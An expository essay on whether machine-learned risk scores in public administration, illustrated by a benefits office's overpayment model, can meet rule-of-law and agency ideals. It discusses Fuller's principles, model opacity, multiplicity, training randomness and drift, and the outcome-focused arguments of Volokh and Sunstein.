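# Building respect for agency and the rule of law into machine-learning systems, and why black-box models make it hard

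## The rule of law, agency, and models learned from data

The rule of law is the ideal of government through public, general, stable rules that bind officials too and that people can follow and contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) traces the ideal to the ancient question of whether the best man or the best laws should rule. Public bodies now make or prepare some of their decisions with machine-learned models, formulas that a computer fits to records of past cases. Such a formula can predict well without supplying a reason that an official could state or a citizen could answer. People disagree about whether engineers and lawyers can do anything about this, and how much it matters if they cannot.

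A benefits office might pay housing support to 50,000 households and have the staff to investigate 500 of them a year. It ranks the households by a risk score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an overpayment, and investigators start at the top. One claimant gets a letter requesting six months of bank statements and telling her that an investigator will visit her home and that her payments are frozen until the investigation ends. She would want to know whether the office is accusing her of anything, what in her file put her on the list, and whether that information is correct. She would also want to know whether she could have done something differently, what she should do next year, who can take her off the list, and what would persuade that person. Telling her that her score was 0.83 would answer none of these questions, even if the score is accurate and the model finds more overpayments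 than the staff found without it.

### Fuller's eight principles and the risk score

Legal philosophers usually start from eight principles that the American jurist Lon Fuller drew from a fable in *The Morality of Law*. In the fable, a king called Rex tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways, each of which yields a principle. The benefits office meets some of these principles better than others.

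1. Laws must be general: they lay down rules for kinds of cases and do not single out individuals. The score looks strong here, since one formula runs over every file.
2. Laws must be public. The office would have to publish what the score counts and how heavily. Many offices would resist, on the ground that dishonest claimants would then tidy up whatever raises a score.
3. Laws must look forward. If a change of address in 2024 pushes up a score that the office introduced in 2026, the claimant answers for a move that nobody could have warned her about.
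4. Laws must be clear, at least to someone with professional help. A spreadsheet of ten thousand numerical weights would be public without being clear.
5. Laws must not contradict each other. Suppose claimants have a duty to report every change in earnings, and in the past records frequent reports went together with overpayments. Then doing her duty raises her score.
6. Laws must ask only what people can do. Nobody can lower her age or undo a divorce. Strictly, the score asks nothing of her at all, so there is no act by which she could comply with it.
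7. Laws must be fairly stable. An office that refits its model every quarter can change who looks suspicious four times a year while every published rule stays the same.
8. What officials do must match the rules they have declared. If the regulations make entitlement depend on income and household size, and the office freezes payments because of features that the regulations never mention, a claimant who studies the regulations learns little about how the office will treat her.

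Fuller thought this last principle, congruence, was the most complex of the eight. John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, explains that it matters because law cannot guide people if officials decide by standards other than the ones they announced.

The office might reply to most of this that the score is not a law, because the rules on who may claim what remain public and unchanged, and the score only tells staff where to look first. This reply has some merit, and few people think that a police force must publish its patrol plans. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws address both citizens, who must comply, and officials, who must deal with those who do not. Although secret instructions can work perfectly well for officials, publicity is required partly so that citizens have notice of any basis on which the state may call them to account.

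The procedural protection owed to someone selected for investigation depends on how the selection affects them. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, asks for full procedural protection where government imposes a "penalty, stigma, or serious loss". A score that stops the payments someone relies on for rent meets that description, but one that only prompts a clerk to reread a form hardly does.

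The Columbia Law Review essay *An Administrative Jurisprudence* observes that statutes empowering agencies are often broad and vague. It argues that the requirement of notice should therefore apply to the more detailed law that agencies themselves issue, because that is what binds private people. The same reasoning applies to the score's inputs and cut-off. If a statute lets the office investigate "where appropriate", they largely determine whom it investigates, and a claimant cannot learn them from the statute alone.

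A fair comparison sets the score against caseworkers' hunches, which the office probably relied on before the model arrived, rather than against a perfect rule. Kristen Rundle's *Administrative Discretion and Governing Relationships* treats such discretion as a distinct legal form that leaves the official free to choose between courses of action, and so makes the relationship with the person affected highly unpredictable. On her account, procedural fairness partly corrects the imbalance by giving that person a say. A caseworker's hunch may be prejudiced and the later explanation of it self-serving, but the claimant can ask for that explanation and dispute it in the caseworker's own terms, which is a modest advantage over the model.

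### Thin and thick conceptions

Fuller's eight principles concern the form of law and how officials administer it, so a legislature could satisfy all or nearly all of them and still pass cruel laws. Theorists who limit the rule of law to form and procedure hold a thin conception of it. Thick conceptions add substantive requirements, such as human rights, democracy, and sometimes private property. The English judge Tom Bingham, who held a thick conception, denied that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people could count as observing the rule of law, however scrupulously it followed its own detailed statutes.

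Tasioulas prefers the thin view because it keeps the rule of law distinct from justice, legitimacy and democracy, for which we already have separate words, and because it gives the ideal's various demands a common character. He also sees a tactical advantage in using it to assess artificial intelligence. The thin view demands less, so AI has the best chance of satisfying it, and if AI fails, it will usually fail thick views too, since most of them include the same formal and procedural demands.

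For the benefits office, the choice between a thick and a thin view determines which complaints count as rule-of-law complaints. Suppose the score harms migrants most. On a thick view that includes equality rights, this breaches the rule of law. On a thin view, it may be a grave injustice and a breach of discrimination law without breaching the rule of law. The complaint that nobody can tell the claimant what counted against her is a rule-of-law complaint on either view, which is a good reason to concentrate on it.

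Thin conceptions differ, however. Waldron complains that philosophers have focused on the form of rules and neglected procedure, and he finds very little about courtrooms in Fuller's eight principles. He adds a second list, which includes an impartial tribunal, representation, the chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, a right to argue about what the law means, and reasons that address the parties' arguments. He says that when people protest that a government has abandoned the rule of law, they usually want these procedural protections restored. For example, lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay asked for hearings, and a clearer statute would not have satisfied them.

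### Why legality has to do with agency

Agency here means a person's capacity to understand their situation, decide for themselves and answer for what they do. Fuller, Joseph Raz and Waldron all connect agency with the rule of law, though their arguments differ somewhat.

Fuller argues that to govern people by rules is to assume that each of them is "a responsible agent, capable of understanding and following rules", and that a government that judges someone under a secret or retroactive law behaves as if that capacity did not matter. His argument depends on a distinction that Rundle brings out between engaging with a person through rules and merely acting upon her. For example, a locked door merely acts upon people, while a sign that forbids entry and states the penalty leaves it to them to read it, weigh it and stay out.

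Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, emphasised planning. *Faces of the Rule of Law* (Waldron, 2023) quotes his claim that law achieves its direct purposes by people "taking note of the law and guiding themselves accordingly". A legal system that does this well treats people as able to plan their own futures. If the claimant knows that savings above a certain sum end her entitlement, she can decide whether to save, spend or report. She can't plan in this way if she knows only that some combination of forty facts may one day lead to an investigation.

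Waldron's own contribution concerns what happens once the state begins to deal with a particular person. Applying a norm to a human being, he writes, differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a human being has a point of view. A hearing lets her present it to someone who must listen and respond. Legal argument requires more of her, because it treats her as able to understand the rationale of the rules and explain why, properly understood, they favour her. Critics of opaque prediction have since developed this connection between the rule of law and agency into principles of private and public agency.

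These two kinds of respect can conflict, as Waldron admits. People need certainty to plan, but a tribunal that listens to argument may change its mind about what the rule requires. Waldron thinks this tension is largely unavoidable and that the ideal includes both certainty and argument. At the benefits office, a fixed, published points table would let claimants predict their treatment but might leave them nothing to argue about except arithmetic. A generous right of appeal to a sympathetic official would let them argue but give them less certainty. A secret score that changes every quarter lets them neither predict their treatment nor argue about it.

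Critics reply that Fuller's eight principles are a matter of craftsmanship rather than morality. H. L. A. Hart, the leading English legal positivist of the period, argued in a review of Fuller's book that they make lawgiving effective for any purpose, including wicked ones. Raz accepted that the rule of law respects people's dignity, but he compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife good as a knife whether a cook or a murderer uses it. He added that the rule of law is largely a negative virtue, because it corrects evils that only law could have created. Cases like apartheid South Africa, which had statutes and courts, make the positivists' point hard to dismiss.

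Fuller replied in the revised edition that governing through rules involves reciprocity. Citizens owe obedience to the declared rules because the government undertakes to judge them only by those rules. If the government breaks that undertaking, the duty to obey loses its basis. He also compared law with managerial direction, in which a boss gets work done through subordinates. The comparison counts against treating legality as mere efficiency. A manager needs instructions that are clear and possible to carry out, but he does not have to bind himself to them and may drop them when they stop serving him. A government under law is bound by its rules even when they stop serving it. Rundle (2022), in *Revisiting the Rule of Law*, reports a related objection that even a ruler who wants law only as a tool must accept some constraint for it to work as law.

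Fuller's reply does not seem to show that legality prevents injustice, and the historical cases count against any strong version of that claim. Its narrower point concerns why legality is valuable. Both camps agree that following the principles is good, but they disagree about what kind of good it is. Most of the other questions about the benefits office depend on the answer. If legality is valuable only because it makes government effective, an opaque score that makes government more effective is a straightforward improvement. But if part of its value lies in addressing people as agents, the claimant loses something even when the score is right about her.

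### How a model comes out of data

A person might write a rule to investigate any claimant whose declared income differs from the tax record by more than 10 per cent for two months running. The person who chose this test can defend it, since a gap between two records of the same income suggests that one of them is wrong. A claimant can check whether the rule applies to her, and she can reply that the tax record is out of date or argue that 10 per cent is too strict for people with irregular hours.

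To build a learned score, the office collects, say, 4,000 past investigations and describes each one by features such as age, household size, months on benefit, changes of address and number of phone calls to the office. It also records a target, the outcome that the model is to predict, which here is whether investigators found an overpayment. The office has outcomes only for households that someone once decided to investigate, so earlier suspicions influence which households appear in the examples. "Overpayment" may also cover fraud, honest mistakes and the office's own errors alike, in which case a high score does not imply wrongdoing by the household.

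Next comes a formula with adjustable numbers in it. One of the simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The weights begin as arbitrary values. To improve them, the computer needs a measure of how wrong they are, which engineers call the loss. A common choice is −ln(score) for a case in which investigators found an overpayment and −ln(1 − score) if they did not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if they found an overpayment and about 2.3 if they did not, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss than confident correct scores. The computer averages the loss over all the examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average, and repeats this many times. Engineers then test the result on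 cases they kept out of the training.

The model outputs a number, and the office must decide what to do with it. The office might investigate every claimant who scores above a threshold, such as 0.7, or it might investigate the 500 with the highest scores because it can only pay for enough investigators to handle that many. Under the second policy, a claimant whose file has not changed can be selected because other people's scores went down.

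People therefore decide which cases to learn from, what to count as a bad outcome and where to put the threshold, and they can give reasons for these decisions. But nobody decides the weights. Suppose the weight on a recent change of address comes out at 0.4, which multiplies the model's estimated odds of an overpayment by about 1.5. If the claimant asks why moving house should count against her, the accurate answer is that giving it that weight reduced the loss on past cases. People who move may forget to update their forms, or earlier caseworkers may have distrusted them, but training the model does not require knowing which, if either, is true. This is data mining in the sense of searching large datasets for patterns that predict an outcome, without any prior account of why they should. Other sets of weights may do about equally well overall while flagging different people, which is called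 model multiplicity.

### Three sources of opacity

The claimant can at least read a logistic regression with ten features, if the office shows it to her. People call systems black boxes for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in an influential 2016 article.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. A vendor may guard its formula as a trade secret, or an office may hide it to keep cheats from adapting. The hidden model may be trivial, even a short points table. Fuller's demand for publicity applies directly here. The remedy is disclosure to the claimant or, where gaming is a real danger, to a court or an auditor.

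Even after disclosure, most people lack the expertise to read code or interpret a regression weight. Law has long had a similar problem, because most people cannot read a tax statute with any confidence. The usual answer is that a competent profession must be able to get a reliable picture of the law and advise the rest of us. A claimant who could find and pay for a statistician would be in a comparable position.

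A model can be too complex even for a statistician to understand. A deep-learning model passes its inputs through many layers of connected nodes, each of which combines signals from the layer before, and it may contain millions of weights. An expert with full access can inspect every number and rerun every calculation, but she may not be able to follow how the numbers together produce this result for this household. The legal difficulty, as Tasioulas explains, is that the nodes do not correspond to the rules and principles that a competent lawyer would weigh. A court can order the office to hand over such a model, but even with a complete copy, the claimant's lawyer may still be unable to tell her what in her file put her on the list.

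## Why learned models are hard to give reasons for

The claimant's lawyer might follow every step of the calculation and still find nothing in it that she would call a reason. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call this problem non-intuitiveness and distinguish it from inscrutability, where the model is too complex to follow. They complain that people who call for explanations tend to treat the two as one. The way the office builds and updates the model creates further difficulties.

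### Rules too complex to follow

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can in practice inspect and understand them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out in her head what the model will output for a given input. This is easier if the model has few inputs and if, as an input changes, the output changes steadily (linearity), never reverses direction (monotonicity) and never jumps (continuity). The ten-feature logistic regression does fairly well on this test. The lawyer could recompute the score with a calculator and tell her client that a recent change of address always raises it.

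A deep-learning model usually takes in many more features, and the effect of one may depend on the others. A change of address might raise the score of a parent who has rarely phoned the office and lower almost everyone else's. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, any of which could interact in this way. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes models that are opaque in practice, because they contain too many weights for anyone to examine, from models opaque in principle, for instance because their layers have no meaning that people can identify. A court could reduce the first kind of opacity, but not the second, by giving an expert more time and money.

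An inscrutable model fails Fuller's demand for clarity, even in its weaker version, which requires only that a competent lawyer can understand the rules. General information about the system would help only a little, because the claimant's complaint is about a particular decision. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, separates opacity about a system's general rules and assumptions from opacity about the factors behind one decision. He thinks developers can reduce the first kind by training a system on published principles, which the public can then debate, but he sees little prospect that this would explain particular decisions.

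Even when a model only adds up points, it can be unclear which reason to give for its decision. Selbst and Barocas cite a hypothetical credit score by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor that adds up points for eight facts about an applicant. Someone who falls one point short would have got the loan with a better score on any of the eight. All eight are therefore equally reasons for the refusal, and a lender who reports only some of them is choosing arbitrarily.

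### Rules that people can read but not defend

Suppose the office replaced its deep-learning model with a one-page table of points that the lawyer could apply by hand. Unlike the model's ten million weights, the table would not be inscrutable, but the lawyer might still not know why the facts in it should matter.

A real credit scorecard that Taylor described in 1980 gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. Applicants who had lived there for 6 to 17 months got 30 points, and those who had lived there for 18 to 41 months got 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas cite the scorecard for its complexity, but an applicant could look up her points for residence in a few seconds. She would find it harder to explain why a lender should prefer someone who has just moved in to someone who has lived at the same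 address for three years.

They call a relationship "nonintuitive" if people cannot reason about it intuitively at all. The term does not cover a surprising relationship that makes sense once somebody explains it. In one of their examples, employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An analytics officer at the company involved guessed that people who install a browser are informed consumers. He may be right, but nobody can tell from the correlation alone.

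Intuition does catch some errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing and came to hospital early, and the staff treated them sooner and more closely. Anyone who knows a little medicine can see that this doesn't make asthmatics safe to send home. Selbst and Barocas then consider a model that relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor could neither explain that pattern nor dismiss it as an accident of the data.

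People also come up with explanations too easily. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background of the photographs. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow; they would have found either version equally convincing.

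Waldron emphasises that people should be able to argue about the rationale of a rule, and non-intuitiveness makes this hard. The claimant can dispute a mismatch with the tax record, but she has little to say if the model gives weight to moving house and the office defends this only by pointing to past cases. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would make it unlawful to rely on a pattern that nobody can explain if it also disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that the pattern may reflect a legitimate factor that nobody has yet identified. They also don't think it would help to insist on causes instead of correlations, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

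They would look for reasons in the record of the model's development, including the options developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. With such a record, the lawyer would at least have somebody to question. She would learn why the developers kept change of address in the model, though the reason may be only that the model predicted worse without it.

### Turning a legal concept into a target

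The development record would probably be most useful on the choice of target. A statute may tell the office to prevent fraud or to help people in need, and courts will have interpreted those words, but somebody still has to decide which column of past outcomes to use as the measure of fraud.

Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) notes that the law uses a person's mental state to distinguish perjury from an innocent misstatement. The office's overpayment target ignores intent. The developers could use convictions instead, but there may be too few to learn from. They could use the amount the office recovered, but then the model would favour investigating people with savings or steady wages, because they can repay. Each target would send investigators to different homes, and none is what the statute means by fraud.

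Need is even harder to measure. If the office measures it by past payments, a household that was afraid to apply will appear to need nothing. The pneumonia model had a similar defect, because it predicted how patients fared under the treatment they got, while the hospital presumably wanted to know how much treatment they needed.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives some idea of how much outcome data can matter in models that predict reoffending. The researchers used an algorithm to label a much larger set of outcomes after release. The resulting models predicted better, had smaller disparities in their error rates, and produced scores that matched experts' beliefs more closely.

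Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions agree with the target, so it cannot show whether the target was a good one. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) note in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that a photograph shows either a cat or a dog, but there is no true credit score to check a prediction against.

Legally, the people with authority to make rules should be the ones who make them, and they should do so in public. Caseworkers also have to decide what fraud means in a hard case, but a court can review their interpretation. When a vendor's developer picks a column as the model's target because it is already in the database, that choice may not appear in any regulation or decision letter. This obstacle has little to do with the mathematics of learning, since the office could publish its target and ask the legislature to approve it, however complex the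 model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when everyone accepts the target, it does not settle which of many equally good models to use. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now call a collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines two models as exhibiting multiplicity if they differ by no more than a small amount on every chosen measure of performance, but by more than some set amount in their behaviour. That behaviour may be their predictions, how fairly they treat different groups, or the explanations they make plausible for a single case.

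It may seem odd that two accurate models can disagree much. Take two models that predict a yes-or-no outcome for 1,000 people, each with 90 per cent accuracy. Each is wrong about 100 people, and they disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × (errors they share)

Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions about the same 1,000 people, and each is wrong about 100 of them. If they make all the same errors, their answers never differ. If they share 80 errors, their answers differ for 40 people. If their errors are statistically independent, they share about 10, and their answers differ for about 180 people. If they share none, their answers differ for 200. With ten such models, every one of the 1,000 people could get an answer from one model that differs from the other nine, if no two models are wrong about the same person.

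A low overall rate of disagreement between models can also hide a high rate among the people they select. Suppose the benefits office has two models that each select 500 of its 50,000 households for investigation, and that 400 households are on both lists. The models treat 200 households differently, only 0.4 per cent of the total. Yet one in five of the households under investigation would not have been selected if the office had used the other model.

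Real models vary in how close they come to the worst case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested medical models and found predictions that depended on the choice of model in every dataset and with every type of model it tried, though to very different extents. It explains that errors create room for disagreement, which matches the arithmetic. The recidivism study is more reassuring. It found that the number of distinct good models is a poor guide to the severity of the problem, which depends on how much their predictions overlap, and it concludes that multiplicity may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) asks under what conditions models trained on independent samples will roughly agree about most cases, so some researchers evidently think better training could reduce disagreement.

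*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that predictions from equally good models varied most near the decision threshold, and that this variation disproportionately affected people from minority groups. The office could check whether the same is true of its own claimants. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several measures, the simplest of which is the range of scores that equally good models give one person. If the claimant's scores range from 0.55 to 0.83 and the threshold is 0.7, the decision about her depends on which model the office happened to adopt.

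A reason for a decision should support that decision over the alternative. Multiplicity undermines reasons such as "your score was above the threshold", because the claimant can reply that an equally accurate model would have put her below it. Emily Black and colleagues call this problem a crisis of justifiability.

But her reply is weaker if anyone could make it. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) notes that it is often trivial to build a model that performs almost identically to another but gives a different prediction for one individual. A rival model built only to clear this claimant therefore proves very little. Her reply would be stronger if the office's own procedure, run on other equally good samples of past cases, often produced a model that cleared her. The paper studies this kind of variation.

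Offices can also act on the disagreement once they have measured it. The recidivism study suggests resolving ambiguous cases in favour of the person concerned, as some legal institutions already do. A benefits office might freeze payments only when nearly all the good models select a household, and have a clerk reread the file in other cases. Staff may also reduce or worsen the effect of multiplicity. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, observes that earlier research shows that models disagree about the same person but generally does not test whether the disagreement changes what human decision-makers do.

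### Chance in training and output

Some of this disagreement arises by chance. Cooper and colleagues call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can describe the variation. Training is stochastic by design, since it may use random subsets of the data. Developers can control this by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but two runs may still differ. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, selects the fastest way to run the code during training, and computer hardware introduces further variation. Cooper and colleagues say probability theory offers no guarantees about variation from these sources.

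The differences can have legal consequences. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who trained models repeatedly with the same procedure, data and software seed. The models should in theory have been identical, but their fairness measures varied by up to 12.6 per cent. In some cases one model met a fairness threshold used in US legal compliance while another failed it.

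Cooper and colleagues therefore argue against applying the slogan "code is law", which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous, to machine learning. The slogan means that software regulates behaviour much as law does, and that governments can in turn regulate software. In their view, it assumes code made of if-then rules, which always produce the same result from the same facts. Judges are not perfectly consistent either, but the law treats unpredictability as a defect, officials have to answer for their decisions, and people can appeal. Cooper and colleagues call machine-learning code lawless because it depends on randomness to work at all.

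The argument is more convincing about training than about use. Once the office has chosen one trained model and stopped changing it, the same file will normally get the same score every time, as Cooper and colleagues accept. The claimant then faces a fixed rule, but chance affected which rule she got. Chance also affects legislation, since an absent member can change a close vote, but the members who voted for a statute can defend its text. If the models from the seventh and eighth training runs test equally well, nobody at the office can explain why the claimant should be scored by the seventh rather than the eighth.

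Developers can remove some of this variation, for example by using PyTorch's deterministic mode, which is considerably slower. Logistic regression largely avoids the problem, because its loss normally has a single lowest point and careful training reaches practically the same weights from any starting point. Models that generate text also introduce chance when they are used, because they usually pick each next word at random from the likely candidates. An office that asked such a model to assess the same file twice might get two different assessments.

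### Rules that change without notice

Even a reproducible model goes out of date. After a rise in rents, honest families may move more often, and a change of address will then predict overpayments less accurately. Engineers call such changes drift. If the office does nothing, the same score gradually changes meaning. Retraining the model on newer cases, however, conflicts with Fuller's demand for stable rules.

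When a legislature amends a statute, it publishes the new text and the date it takes effect, but an office that retrains a model may not think it has changed any rule. *Observational Multiplicity* describes how new data leave the procedure for selecting a model unchanged, so the new model is in principle as valid as the old one. The office could therefore sincerely say that its policy is the same as last year, even though its treatment of a claimant has reversed.

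Retraining also makes models harder to review. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about military systems, warn that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone can complete a full review of the old version. Appeals against benefits decisions can easily take longer. By the time of the hearing, the office may no longer run the model that selected the claimant, and unless it kept a copy, nobody can establish what the rule was. The office could remedy this administratively by keeping every version, recording which one it applied to whom, and changing models only on announced dates.

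### When one system decides everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman doubt that arbitrariness is wrong in itself. An employer who hires only people who like puns is probably foolish, but they think employers have no general duty to job applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. They argue that a wrong arises when many employers or lenders rely on the same system, so that a person it misjudges cannot find work or credit anywhere. Shutting someone out of an important part of life requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Switching to different vendors may not help, since systems trained on similar data may reject the same people. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend choosing a model at random from a set of good ones for each decision, so that a person one model rejects has a chance with another.

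Their premise about private employers does not apply well to the state. A benefits office has no interests of its own that it is free to pursue badly. It spends public money for purposes set by statute, and it owes claimants reasons connected with those purposes. Even a single arbitrary decision by an official can therefore be wrong. The point about scale applies to the state with more force, because the office is usually the only one a claimant can apply to.

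If equally good models make mostly the same predictions, as the recidivism study suggests they sometimes do, the choice of model affects few people, so arbitrariness is less of a concern. But the remedy, in which the office draws one of the models at random, does not help a person whom all of them misjudge. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* notes that models can agree on wrong predictions, and takes this as a sign of shared bias. A person misjudged in this way needs someone to correct the error. This supports Creel and Hellman's central claim that uniform exclusion does harm whether or not the rule behind it is arbitrary.

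Random choice also has a drawback for claimants that it may not have for job-seekers. Two households with identical files could get different treatment, and neither could have predicted it. That seems tolerable for an announced programme of random checks, like those some tax authorities run, but much less so when the draw decides which household loses its rent money.

### What an interpretable model would remove

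An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so using one would remove inscrutability. The claimant's lawyer could recompute the score, find a mistake in the file and show how much difference it made. An interpretable model would also remove most of the randomness in training if, like logistic regression, it has a single best fit to the data.

A readable scoring table would not make the patterns it uses intelligible unless its developers also restricted it to features whose relevance people can explain. Selbst and Barocas note that some developers of simple recidivism models do this. The target the table predicts would still depend on someone's interpretation of the statute. Other models would still be equally accurate, although some researchers see the large number of such models as a reason to expect that at least one of them is simple. The office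 could also keep changing the table every quarter, but the claimant could compare the old and new versions and see that moving house now adds four points to her score instead of two.

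## The view that results matter more than process

Suppose the benefits office's unreadable model found more overpayments than the staff did, accused fewer honest people and treated similar households more consistently. Several legal scholars would advise the office to keep using it. They accept that what happens inside a learned model looks nothing like legal reasoning. But they think people need courts and agencies mainly for their decisions, and that a sound decision is little or no worse for being reached in an unfamiliar way.

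### Complying and conforming

People comply with a rule when they let it guide what they do, and merely conform when they produce results that match it. A driver who sees a 30 mph limit and slows down is complying. A driver whose old van cannot go faster than 30 is only conforming, and would pass a 20 mph sign at the same speed.

Tasioulas applies these terms to Fuller's principle of congruence, which requires officials to act on the rules they have declared. If conformity is enough, a court can check for congruence by comparing decisions with the law, and a black-box model may do well. If congruence requires compliance, the law must also have helped to produce the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a network whose nodes do not correspond to legal rules.

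Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the courts, thinks machines should be judged by how their results compare with people's. Tasioulas quotes his advice to ask whether machines can deliver decisions as good as a judge's by using their own capabilities, such as processing power and vast amounts of data. Susskind calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine can do a person's work only by copying how the person does it. Much of the appeal of his view is that machines could give decisions to people who now get none. Tasioulas cites Susskind's figures for the backlog of cases, which are 30 million in India and 100 million in Brazil. A litigant near the end of such a queue might well prefer a sound ruling from a machine this year to a judge's ruling in ten years.

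### Volokh's blind test

The American law professor Eugene Volokh develops the idea further in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), where he proposes a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers each carry out ten tasks, such as writing a judicial opinion. Ten experts grade the work without knowing which work was the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, because that is the person it would replace. For a seat on the Supreme Court, the standard would be the average candidate.

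On questions of law, the experts judge how persuasive they find each opinion. Volokh reasons that a program able to write winning briefs could write an opinion for each possible result and issue the most persuasive one. He would test fact-finding differently.

He then imagines two AI judges, Hal and Robby. Judge Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for reconciling them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, a process few people would call following rules. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would prefer Robby. "Rule-following is as rule-following does", he writes. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so in his view a system that gets better results without them lacks nothing essential. He treats compassion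 the same way, since litigants need compassionate judgments and the panel can grade opinions for compassion as well as for law.

Volokh expects that an AI judge would have to publish opinions, because decisions alone would not be credible. His view therefore does not support an office that tells a claimant only that she scored 0.83. But the opinion only has to give reasons that support the result, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how the program reached it.

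Volokh would begin with arbitration, where both sides can consent. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then approve any program that produced those results. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner writes about Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association and has been developing an AI decision-maker there.

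Relying on persuasion is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Volokh argues that experts who find the argument for a result persuasive have concluded that the result is correct, and that the people who choose human judges have biases too. But a skilled advocate can win with the weaker case. If a program learned to write almost irresistible opinions for either side, the small difference in persuasiveness between its best opinion for each side would be a poor guide to what the law requires.

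### Noise in human decisions

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, starts from the failings of human officials. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he distinguishes bias, a systematic error in one direction, from noise, unwanted variability in judgments. With Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, he divides noise into three kinds. Occasion noise occurs when the same judge decides differently on different days, perhaps because her football team lost at the weekend. Level noise occurs when some judges are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise occurs when judges differ in what they are harsh about, so that one is severe with defendants whom another treats leniently.

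They cite an inconsistency in US asylum decisions that is hard to defend. In a study of applications randomly allocated to judges, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Because random allocation gives judges similar mixes of cases over time, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap. These two judges were the extremes, and the choice of judge presumably mattered less for most applicants. Even so, an applicant would have learned more about her prospects from the judge's name than from the asylum statute.

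Sunstein says an algorithm gives the same application the same answer in January and June. He admits that it may be consistently wrong and may reproduce discrimination present in its inputs or in the outcome it predicts. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) describes his advice to weigh costs and benefits and to prefer algorithms where they are less likely than officials to err.

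This consistency holds only within a single fixed model. When an office adopts one of many equally accurate models, chance enters once, in the choice of model, and affects every claimant together instead of each one separately. Language models make consistency even less certain because they involve an element of chance. A speaker at a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School objected to the "inherently random and arbitrary choices" in their design.

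Variation between decisions does not always breach the rule of law, either. Tasioulas distinguishes decisions that depart from the law from decisions that differ but stay within the range the law allows, such as a lighter and a heavier sentence for the same offence. Only the first kind clearly breaches the rule of law. He also argues that judges who depart from a rule to prevent an unforeseen injustice are not necessarily noisy, because they may be responding reliably to a good reason.

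### Predicting who will flee

Bail is a favourable case for the outcome view, because the law in some American jurisdictions requires judges to predict how likely a defendant is to flee before trial. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that used the same data judges have at the hearing, including criminal history and the current charge, and compared its choices with the judges' own. Sunstein discussed the results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

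The algorithm's choices could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced the jail rate by up to 41.9 per cent with the same level of crime. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of these released defendants, 56.3 per cent failed to return to court, and police rearrested 62.7 per cent. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious.

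The gains are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled. Sunstein cautions that algorithms do better than people across large populations but cannot predict with certainty what will happen in an individual case. Even among the released defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent, about 44 in every 100 came back to court.

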